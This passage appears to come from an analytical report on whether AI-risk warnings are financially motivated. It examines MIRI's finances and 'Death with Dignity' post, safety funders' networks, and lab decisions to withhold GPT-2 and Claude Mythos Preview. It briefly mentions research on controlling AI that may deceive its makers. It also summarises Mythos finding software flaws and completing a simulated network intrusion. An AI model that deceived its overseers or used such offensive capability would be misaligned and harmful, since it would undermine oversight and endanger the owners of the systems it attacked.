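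### Which parts were a joke

The post's April Fool's Day date and its headline, which called "Death with Dignity" MIRI's new strategy, confused people. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all a joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then tells the reader to decide which world to live in by working out what is true.

In a later comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, a MIRI employee explained that only the headline and this last answer were jokes. The rest was an honest account of Yudkowsky's beliefs, no more hyperbolic than his other posts. The employee said the post did not describe a strategy, since neither a high p(doom) nor a way of staying motivated is one. According to the comment, MIRI had not given up on reducing the danger, and it did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity or tell them what probabilities to hold.

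They did not all agree with him, either. The same employee had surveyed MIRI's researchers a year earlier, and the five who answered put the chance of a bad outcome at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Three of the five therefore gave humanity about a one in three chance of avoiding one. Five answers may not represent the rest, but these would be strange if the organization had settled on despair as its message.

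The comment also mentioned that the *Financial Times* had reported Soares's view in 2014 that there was only a 5 percent chance of building adequate safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after some important people in the field impressed him at a conference in Puerto Rico, then less hopeful again. Yudkowsky had talked about trying to "die with more dignity" in a conversation that MIRI published in November 2021. So the pessimism was years old when the post appeared, which counts against the idea that he invented it in 2022 for gain. It also makes any comparison of donations before and after the post less informative, because attentive donors already knew what he thought.

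A skeptic could suggest that despair protected MIRI's reputation rather than its income, because the failure of MIRI's program is weak evidence against MIRI if the problem is too hard for anyone. This is a real possibility. Yudkowsky's contempt for rival approaches fits it, but Soares's admission in 2020 that MIRI might simply have done the work badly fits it less well.

### How readers took it

In one of the most prominent replies, a reader rejected the goal of helping humanity die with dignity, writing that it amounted to giving up, whatever the odds, and that he would not fight as hard for it. Another said that seeing the post so strongly upvoted made him feel as if he were going crazy. One reader had cried over it and guessed, without data, that between 10 and 40 percent of AI researchers were badly hurt by thinking about such things every day. But the post motivated some readers. One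 wrote that it had finally convinced him to try to solve alignment himself, since he could no longer count on the experts to do it, and two others said much the same.

A climate activist recommended the methods her movement had developed for dealing with burnout, and reported that people had turned out not to need optimism for the kind of hope that makes them act. Another commenter worried about people outside the forum. His brother had decided to ignore the dangers of AI because he considered Yudkowsky an alarmist and a bit like a cult leader.

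The most developed alternative was *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games such as Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit losses, works out which unlikely draws would be enough to win, and plays as if one of them were coming. The post accepts Yudkowsky's odds and claims to recommend the same strategy with a different frame of mind. It calls "dying with dignity" depressing and notes that a web search for the phrase mostly returns results about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives.

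Critics of this proposal replied that a card player can list the cards left in the deck, but nobody knows what humanity's outs are. They added that people who think they have found the only out may do something reckless to get it, which Yudkowsky had warned against. The author agreed that this was a danger but thought a shortage of good plans was a bigger one. The author cited a conversation the day before in which a leading alignment researcher said their motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure. This is about the most direct evidence that the pessimism harmed the field's work, but it is one unnamed person's remark, reported second-hand, and the author admitted not knowing how large the effect was.

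### Looking for the cost

MIRI's revenue fell from $25.6 million in 2021 to $1.9 million in 2022, according to Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the annual returns (Form 990) that MIRI files as an American charity. That is a drop of 93 percent in the year of the "death with dignity" post. Revenue was $1.86 million in 2023 and $1.53 million in 2024, according to MIRI's *Form 990* (2025). ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* puts expenses in 2024 at $6.51 million.

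| Year | Income | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $6.4 million in gifts by December | $7.7 million |
| 2021 | $25.6 million | $6.8 million |
| 2022 | $1.9 million | $5.3–5.4 million |
| 2023 | $1.9 million | between $5.4 and $7.7 million |
| 2024 | $1.5 million | $6.5 million |

The comparison with 2021 is misleading because the two cryptocurrency gifts made up $20 million of that year's revenue. One of them was meant to last until 2025, but the filing records all of it as 2021 revenue. A fairer starting point is 2020, when MIRI had $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, about $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another grantmaker), and about $1.1 million from everyone else.

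The loss of Open Philanthropy's funding accounts for most of the later fall in revenue. Its grant ran out at the end of 2021, and MIRI's later revenues, below $2 million, are too small to include a renewal of similar size. Yudkowsky wrote the post three months after the grant ran out, so the post cannot have caused that. It might have discouraged a later renewal, but a simpler explanation is that Open Philanthropy had doubted MIRI's research since 2016, and by 2021 MIRI had stopped believing in its main program too. MIRI also had $20 million from other donors and needed the money less.

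Excluding Open Philanthropy's grants, MIRI took in about $2 million in 2020, close to its total revenue in 2022 and about 30 percent more than its total revenue in 2024. The later totals probably include a good deal of investment income, so gifts fell further than these figures show. The decline could reflect a modest effect of pessimism on ordinary donors, but it could also have happened because MIRI had stopped asking for donations.

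Staff numbers are no clearer, because MIRI's team was largest in 2020 and the group began to shrink its research late that year, more than a year before the post. Intellispect lists 32 employees for 2022. The departures MIRI announced in December 2020 resulted from its change of direction, and none of its later updates mentions anyone who left or turned down a job because of what Yudkowsky wrote. People seldom explain publicly why they didn't apply for a job, so it would be hard to tell whether the post put off applicants.

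MIRI also stopped sending its newsletter in July 2022 and resumed only in April 2024 (MIRI, 2024). In between, ChatGPT launched and AI risk became front-page news. A group trying to turn alarm into donations would have been unlikely to stop writing to its supporters during that period.

### Why there was no fundraiser

MIRI held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. It first skipped one in 2020, when its research program had failed and it had no plan to offer donors. Yudkowsky's pessimism became well known only later, which suggests it wasn't why the gap began. The failed program explains the 2020 decision well but the following years less well, since MIRI might have asked for money to look for a new plan.

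MIRI's reserves explain those years better. It likes to keep enough money for two years, and the gifts of 2020 and 2021 gave it more than that, while its annual expenses fell by 30 percent between 2020 and 2022. It had intended to hold a fundraiser at the end of 2024, but by then it had spent less than planned and made money on the stock market, and it still expected to end the year with $16 million. MIRI told donors that it did not urgently need money, and mainly asked them to indicate whether they would support its new work.

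Cryptocurrency prices affect the size of the gifts. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says that MIRI has historically received substantial support from cryptocurrency donors in boom years, and that the market was down in late 2025. A fall in prices after 2021 could have cut MIRI's income even if Yudkowsky had written nothing. It did not reduce the large 2021 gift, because MIRI had sold the tokens after receiving them.

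The change of work is the hardest explanation to separate from pessimism, because MIRI changed its work after losing hope in the research. Its old donors had paid for mathematics and engineering, and it did not know how many would pay for public campaigning. In that way pessimism about solutions did put income at risk, though more through what MIRI did than through what Yudkowsky wrote. Closing the main program that donors had supported is also better evidence of sincerity than the post, since a group that only wanted its supporters' money could have reported "steady progress", as MIRI had in 2019, for a few more years.

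MIRI's reserves make the post weaker evidence that Yudkowsky meant what he said. A charity that lives from month to month takes a serious risk when its founder announces that its work has failed. But MIRI could count on $2.5 million a year from a single donor until 2024, almost half of what it spent in 2022, so the post put his colleagues' salaries at little immediate risk.

### From research to a call for a halt

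MIRI changed its purpose in 2023. Malo Bourgon became chief executive that October and explained the new strategy in an update a few months later. MIRI now considered it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time to prevent extinction. It would continue some research, but its main aim would be an international agreement to stop progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understood how to control it. If governments would not agree to stop, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

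Bourgon wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic about technical solutions but slightly less pessimistic overall. ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to talk about extinction, and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium had been the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). Bourgon wrote that policy work still seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

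Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better at research than at public relations, and that empirical studies for government scientists and decision makers at the labs would achieve more than philosophical arguments for the public. Such a footnote would be unusual in a fundraising document.

Other people in the field were divided. MIRI (2024) also published the update on LessWrong, where one commenter argued that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. He pointed out that physicists had searched for the ether for decades before Einstein did without it, and he feared that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would keep newcomers from trying. Another commenter warned that if alignment research soon made progress, or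 seemed to, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A reader replied that this would be fair, because people who make wrong predictions should lose credibility.

On the EA Forum, by contrast, readers of MIRI (2024) praised the group for its "epistemic humility" in giving up the approach it was best known for. Pessimism seems to have lowered MIRI's standing with some people and raised it with others, but nobody has measured the net effect.

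### A bestseller, a shortfall and two large gifts

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if anyone creates a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, and millions of people watched interviews with the two men. MIRI (2025) reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it had earned, and that it did not expect any net income from sales. That counts against a critic who could cite the book as an example of selling doom for profit. But MIRI did not say how much the book had cost, and a loss on sales does not settle whether the publicity later brought in enough donations to make up for it.

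MIRI held a fundraiser in December 2025. It expected to finish the year with $10 million in reserves and to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it needed another $6 million to cover two years of spending. It asked donors for $4.4 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million. The appeal described the default outcome of superintelligence as "lethal", but said in the same sentence that "the situation is not hopeless", because governments could still stop anyone from building it. MIRI proposed to spend the donations on promoting that remedy.

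Donors gave $1,802,437, which was 41 percent of what MIRI had asked them for. The $1,600,000 match brought the total to $3,402,437. MIRI's announcement also gives the total as $3,409,437, but the parts add up to the lower figure. MIRI called this the best fundraiser in its history, but it fell well short of its target even with one of the most frightening books of the year to its name. The weak cryptocurrency market may partly explain the shortfall.

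About 350 people gave. The 195 new donors contributed roughly $685,000, or 38 percent of the money, and the 155 returning donors gave the rest, about twice as much each on average. Even if the book brought in all the new donors, which is unlikely, their gifts would cover about five weeks of MIRI's spending, so raising the alarm with the general public doesn't seem to bring in much money.

MIRI might have attracted more people if it had been more willing to account for its results. A commenter on the EA Forum appeal asked MIRI to list its past projects with their costs and outcomes, as other charities do. An employee replied that MIRI wanted donors who would back a series of unusual experiments, most of which would fail, and that people who preferred to buy a definite product should give less to MIRI. This position probably limits how many people donate, whatever MIRI says about extinction.

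In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet MIRI's fundraising target. Soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times what all the donors to the December appeal gave together. MIRI says the fundraiser and the two gifts roughly tripled its reserves. Together they added $16.3 million to the $10 million it had expected to hold, an increase to about 2.6 times that amount, which is close to MIRI's figure.

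Two people therefore supplied 79 percent of the new money. This is consistent with a very pessimistic group losing many small donors and making up for it with a few rich ones who agree with it. It is not proof, because MIRI already depended on a few rich donors when it was still doing mathematics. Moskovitz was also not a new supporter, since Good Ventures had funded MIRI's work for years. MIRI's announcement gives no reason for his new gift. He may have found the alarm more convincing in 2026, or he may have preferred the campaign for a halt over the research that his own grantmaker had doubted.

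Neither explanation would show that hopelessness brings in money. When MIRI was at its most hopeless, in 2022, it took in $1.9 million and asked for very little. It received the $16.3 million after it had found something governments could do and had begun asking for money to persuade them. Gifts that large do give MIRI an interest in the danger looking grave, but also an equal interest in people believing that a halt is still possible.

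## What funding records show about other safety groups

Many other safety groups, like MIRI, depend on a few rich donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven organizations that pay for AI safety work. By its estimates, they gave about $554 million in 2025, 72 percent of it from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The figures are rough, and they count some money twice because some of these funders give through one another.

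| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Six others | $49 million | about $130 million |

Most of Coefficient Giving's money still comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview mainly advises other rich donors. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its grant money depends on a lab's success. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

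Tallinn chooses which groups to fund with the help of advisers, called recommenders. In 2025, twelve of them each estimated how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, then revised their estimates after talking to one another. Tallinn specified how far he wanted to defer to each adviser, software combined the answers, and he could adjust the final sums. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the recommended grants totaled $34.33 million, well above the planned $10 million to $20 million. About 86 percent of the money went to work on AI, by one outside count.

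### The case that money rewards alarm

The best evidence for the accusation comes from the account that the field's largest funder gives of its own growth. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of those programs reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The first reason he or she gives for the increase is that AI able to transform the world may arrive within a few years. The post adds that people who took this possibility seriously "are looking increasingly correct". It also describes staff urging grantees to ask for more, including money for higher salaries. Applicants can learn from the post that the funder believes time is short and wants to spend quickly.

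SFF's list seems to support the critics even more strongly. The largest recommendation, $2.035 million, was for the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of superintelligence arriving within a few years. The AI Policy Institute came second with $1.635 million, and MIRI third with $1.607 million. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits, off-switches and other restrictions on AI, so a group that thinks AI needs restricting has a better chance of getting funding from him than one that doesn't.

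Two of the twelve recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, which creates an apparent conflict of interest. They sat on a six-person panel that recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. A separate three-person panel recommended the other $1.561 million. The panels could talk to each other, so they were not fully independent, but there is no sign in the record that MIRI's leaders voted themselves the money.

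Coefficient Giving's growth has other explanations too. The post says its author's expectations changed because of rapid progress in AI, the labs' revenue and personal experience with the tools, none of which a grantee controls. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors and wants groups to be ready for them, which is why it is expanding its giving to global health and farm animals too. Still, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that AI giving rose by 109 percent in 2025, while total giving rose by more than 50 percent, to over $1 billion. Funding did rise with alarm about AI, but mainly because the donor itself was alarmed.

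### "The AI Timelines Scam" and its mirror image

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" that this kind of money distorts forecasts. She said that people who claim AI is coming soon attract funding because both building it and making it safe then look urgent, while someone who thinks it is fifty years away has less to offer a donor. In her account, this can happen without anyone lying, since the pressure can influence people without their noticing. As a sign that the distortion was widespread, she cited a survey in which 73 percent of technology executives expected the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, within ten years.

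She also objected to secrecy. Some researchers expected AI soon but kept their reasons private because they feared that explaining which techniques would work might help someone build it. Outsiders then had to take the forecast on trust from people who might gain by it. As a compromise, a reader suggested that researchers publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning they were withholding.

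Many readers disliked the word "scam", which they thought treated honest but biased reasoning as fraud. Others denied that the bias ran in the direction Taylor described. They pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the most respected researchers in the field, were all saying publicly that human-level AI was far off. Academics remembered earlier booms that had ended with funders withdrawing, so caution was better for their reputations than excitement. One critic said that anyone could write an equally persuasive essay about the pressures toward long timelines. Taylor replied that those pressures also existed and could be weighed with the others, but nobody in the exchange measured either.

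One participant who had been skeptical of the excitement admitted six years later that they had badly underestimated AI's practical effects and that the boosters had been broadly right, whatever their incentives. That doesn't refute Taylor's account of the incentives, because a forecast can be biased and still turn out to be right.

Yudkowsky thinks the money favored understating the danger rather than overstating it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), he wrote that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had overly long AI timelines and overly low estimates of the danger, and that these beliefs controlled the funding. He claimed that when Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its mind, it gave all the prize money to critiques arguing for later AI and less risk.

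Some people who replied to Yudkowsky disputed his account of the history. One said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios in which AI came within thirty years and the chance of ruin was above 10 percent, and that many of its staff believed in such scenarios. Another person recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy said they took short timelines seriously. The two wanted this kept quiet because they feared that others would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous, and would rush to build it. If the recollection is accurate, they were hiding their alarm when, according to Taylor's theory, they should have been advertising it.

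### Maps of the network

Critics have traced connections among these groups since at least 2023, when the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt catalogued them and *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in Washington. More recent accounts also include shares in Anthropic. *Follow the Power* (2026), a partisan newsletter article about Jacob Coxon's resignation, notes that staff of Encode AI and the AI Futures Project were among the first to repost his warning, within about fifteen minutes. SFF had recommended $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for AI Futures. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round, worth $124 million, in 2021. The article concedes that no document shows him directing anyone to post. People who work on the same subject and share friends would also react quickly to news about it, even without a common donor.

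The writer Kevin Bass made a more elaborate accusation in September 2026. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify his claims, he said that talk of doom raises the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, and that the shares fund foundations that support METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models. Moskovitz answered that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. *Forbes* estimated that the holding might be as much as 0.8 percent of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, that would be worth $12 billion, twelve times Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety grants for 2026. Moskovitz's answer rules out a personal financial motive, but his foundation can still have an interest in Anthropic doing well, because it would have more money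 to give away.

METR accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs, though the labs give it extensive free access to their models. Its rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, except senior decision makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. The donors METR now names include SFF and funds pooled by Longview, but neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures. The list doesn't rule out an indirect connection to either, because it is incomplete and money can pass through a pooled fund.

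Bass's theory also requires METR's donors to want both frightening stories and favorable safety reviews, on the assumption that each raises the share price. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. METR may have been doing Anthropic a favor or giving its honest opinion, but its conclusion is odd if donors are paying for alarm.

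Tallinn's grants fit the investment theory even less well. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and Tallinn is its only publicly named funder, according to *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026), a hostile account. A ban would forbid the product on which much of Anthropic's valuation depends. An investor who cared only about his shares would probably fund rules that hampered Anthropic's rivals rather than a ban that stopped Anthropic.

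### Gray Swan and the California bill

In 2024 critics identified a safety advocate who seemed likely to profit directly from regulation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, with Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, according to a supporter's account, *SB 1047*. On 19 July Sanjana Friedman reported in the online magazine Pirate Wires (2024) that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, which had launched publicly three days earlier and sold tools for AI safety compliance. Friedman also reported that his nonprofit had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

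This looked like the compliance business that Ng described. It would have had a real market, since a later California State Assembly analysis confirms that the bill would have required third-party audits of developers' safeguards.

Gray Swan replied in a public statement that it was not a compliance auditor, would not become one, and did not depend on the bill for its business. It also announced that, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. A supporter later valued the stake at about $20 million, but that can only be a guess because such a new company has no market price.

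Hendrycks's decision to give up his stake is fairly good evidence that he didn't back the bill to make money from Gray Swan, since divesting would have defeated that purpose but not the purpose of someone who wanted the bill for its own sake. The evidence would be stronger if he had divested before the article appeared. It also doesn't rule out other rewards, such as influence or a reputation for integrity, which divesting would have increased. But the compliance business explains little of what he said, because he had organized the extinction statement more than a year before Gray Swan launched. It also earned him nothing from the law, because the governor vetoed the bill.

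### Groups with different messages

If donors simply paid for alarm, the most alarming groups should be the richest. They are not.

| Group | What it does | Money on record | Main named funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | New group for alignment research | $160 million grant | Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | Research on controlling AI that may deceive its makers | over $70 million for two years | Coefficient Giving |
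| METR | Tests of AI systems | $71 million in new commitments within six months | Many, including SFF |
| Epoch AI | Data on AI progress | $68 million for three years | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | Research and training | over $30 million committed in 2025 | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF |
| MIRI | Campaign for a halt | $8 million in planned spending for 2026 | Moskovitz, SFF, anonymous donors |
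| AI Futures Project | Scenarios of imminent superintelligence | $2 million recommended in 2025 | SFF |

Resolution's grant would fund MIRI for twenty years at MIRI's 2026 budget. Epoch AI does not campaign about extinction. Its $68 million comes to nearly $23 million a year, and Epoch AI's *Support us* records a payment of $22.7 million, about one year's share, in October 2026. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes money for expanding research and building up the field, which is also a constructive program.

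The ranking fits the theory that donors want a believable remedy, but the sums also depend on things other than each group's message. Research on large models requires computers and engineers who could work at a lab, while a campaign mainly needs staff and publicity. The sums aren't directly comparable either, since some are multi-year grants and others are one funder's share or a year's spending. American tax rules limit how much lobbying an ordinary charity may do, and some foundations give only or mainly to such charities, so a campaign may have less money because of its legal form. Four of the five richest groups also got much of their money from Coefficient Giving, so the table reflects its preferences more than those of donors in general.

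Groups with different messages, such as MIRI and Redwood, also have different leaders, histories and results, so comparing their funding can't isolate the effect of the message. Following one group over time has a similar problem, because a group that changes its message often changes its work as well, as MIRI did in 2023. To isolate the effect, a researcher would need to send funders the same proposal from comparable teams, changing only the stated probability of catastrophe. No one seems to have tried this.

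### What alarm costs

People who join a nonprofit because of their worries often give up money. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he had given up his OpenAI equity rather than sign an agreement that would have kept him from talking about the company. He later came to lead the AI Futures Project, the group at the top of SFF's list, but a grant to an organization is a poor substitute for shares in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving wants to fund salaries that can "compete for top talent", which suggests a broader pay gap that its money is now narrowing. As the gap narrows, taking a job at a safety group will be weaker evidence of what a person believes.

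Labs can also make criticism expensive. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, during its legal fight with Elon Musk. A small charity may struggle to afford the lawyers it needs to respond. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, and David Sacks of the White House had separately suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires. The groups called this an attempt to intimidate them. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was paying its critics, but a group deciding whether to speak out still has to consider the legal bill.

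According to *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), lab employees who worry about extinction usually speak publicly only after they leave, because the culture discourages speaking out and some lack permission. A company that wanted to use its employees' fears as advertising would have less reason to keep those employees quiet.

The newest complaint is that money protects Anthropic from criticism by safety groups. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company unsafe. Hendrycks said that month that some groups had declined to sign for fear of losing relationships or funding. He named none of them, so nobody can check whether they refused out of fear or disagreement. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's competing lab xAI, among the signers.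 Hendrycks also has ties to xAI. Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, described him as its safety adviser, and TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* traces the job to an email he sent to Babuschkin.

His organization, the Center for AI Safety, made the general version of the claim in its newsletter. *AISN #86* (2026) says that Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety, and that researchers hold back criticism to protect future grants and jobs. The claim about funding is wrong at present, because Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn provide most of the identifiable money and none of them runs Anthropic. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the largest donors have owned Anthropic shares and that Anthropic's people may soon become large donors themselves. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and early employees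 say the company matches their donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. A group planning its budget for 2028 therefore has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic.

Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode openly criticized Anthropic in 2026 over a draft bill, among other things, and that Dario Amodei answered him at length. Calvin criticized the company even though Encode receives money from Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. If other groups do hold back from criticizing Anthropic out of fear, that complicates the accusation that money rewards alarm, because donors with Anthropic shares may reward warnings about AI in general while discouraging warnings about Anthropic.

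### Chosen for pessimism, or made pessimistic

Donors can make a field more pessimistic just by choosing whom to fund. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers think catastrophe is likely, and a donor who agrees with them funds 50 of those 100. Every funded researcher is then a pessimist, although the money has persuaded no one. If the grants had instead changed people's minds, the list of grantees would look the same, but their estimates of the risk would have risen after the money arrived.

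The records give better evidence for selection, in which donors fund people who already share their concerns. Tallinn states his priorities openly, so applicants know them. Kokotajlo was worried enough to give up his equity before he led a group that Tallinn funded, and Yudkowsky was worried long before he had a large donor. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* (2023) described a similar process in publicity. It argued that the people warning of extinction may have reached their views in good faith, but that companies with something to gain had made them prominent.

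Evidence that funding influences grantees' views is harder to find, though it would be surprising if it had no influence. Yudkowsky complained about Open Philanthropy partly because he thought grantees tell a grantmaker what it wants to hear. He thought they were being paid to sound too calm, but the same process would push them to sound more alarmed now that the largest funder expects powerful AI soon. He blames the people who select and reward an opinion more than those who hold it. A fair test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, asking both groups to estimate the danger before the decision and again two years later. If only the winners became more pessimistic, the money would be the likely cause.

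Either process makes agreement among safety groups less informative than it looks. When SFF's three largest grantees all warn that superintelligence may come soon, their opinions are not independent, because the donor's view of the danger helped decide which groups had the money to publicize their views.

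## What the labs' sales, share offerings and delays show

A frontier lab can back up its warnings by refusing to sell a product, which a safety group can't do. Critics answer that refusing can be good publicity. Their usual examples are GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April 2026.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. The company released a small version but withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, but admitted it was not sure the decision was right. Headline writers expressed much less doubt and called the model too dangerous to release. Several researchers accused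 OpenAI of seeking publicity.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but nobody had documented much actual harm. Machine-written spam and fake news became common some years later, when better models were available. OpenAI had correctly predicted how people would misuse such models but expected it to happen sooner than it did. Holding GPT-2 back probably prevented little, since a copy existed after six months.

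OpenAI did get attention. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. The timing fits the critics' accusation, but no public document connects the investment to the warning, and a model that wrote so well would have interested Microsoft even if OpenAI had not issued one. OpenAI had no language model on sale until 2020, so it gave up no revenue by waiting, and the delay is weak evidence of how strongly it believed its own warning.

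Dario Amodei was one of the researchers behind GPT-2, and Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director. Both later helped found Anthropic, which had a large business by the time it faced a similar decision.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. It said attackers could do great damage with such a model, and gave access only to selected organizations that would use it to find and repair flaws. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired, and Anthropic couldn't describe them without helping attackers, so outsiders at first had to take most of the claim on trust.

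Outside evidence of what Mythos could do soon followed. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that sells nothing, tested the model that month on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever finished it. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, repaired 271 flaws Mythos had found. METR estimated that the model could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, the limit of what its tests could measure.

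The security firm AISLE disputed how special Mythos was. It gave small, cheap models the pieces of code containing some of Anthropic's best examples of flaws, and they recognized many of them. This is easier than searching millions of lines without being told where to look, and AISLE sells a competing service. But if cheap models can do much of the work of finding flaws, keeping Mythos from the public protects less than Anthropic suggested.

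Altman called the launch fear-based marketing, and on a podcast that April he compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and then selling them a shelter. His criticism fits Ng's imaginary executive, who warns about a danger and sells the protection. But a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered its own cybersecurity model only to vetted users, which makes his criticism less persuasive. Both companies may have been marketing, but OpenAI's decision suggests that its staff also saw a reason to limit access.

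Anthropic did gain customers from the restricted launch. It gave the first participants up to $100 million in free use and set the price after that at five times that of its previous best model. In June it extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), a blog post summarizing the company's announcements. Anthropic said then that many other companies might have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them with fewer safeguards. A power company that reads this has a good reason to join the program, whether the warning is overstated or accurate.

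Private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, before the Mythos announcement, and at $965 billion in May, after it. Sales of its coding tools were growing extremely fast in the same months, so the increase can't be credited to the warning. A general release would also have brought in money, probably from far more customers, unless Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them. Such a shortage would be an ordinary reason to restrict an expensive model, and outsiders can't tell how much it mattered.

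Of the two cases, Mythos is better evidence both that a warning can be profitable and that a warning can be accurate. Both warnings were about what people might do with a particular model, not about extinction, and others could test them within months.

### What a prospectus can prove

Anthropic's most formal statement about danger is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October in order to sell shares to the public. About 93 of the 335 pages describe risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which had sold shares in June, described its risks in 38 of more than 250 pages.

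Anthropic made headlines by warning investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". As Boston 25 News quotes the sentence, the risk arises if developers don't use enough safeguards and oversight, and particularly if people misuse or weaponize the systems or let them act with great autonomy. The warning also seems to be partly a report of other people's opinions. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic wrote that researchers and policymakers had warned of such dangers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company acknowledged the same concern "within our organization". Amodei has publicly put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

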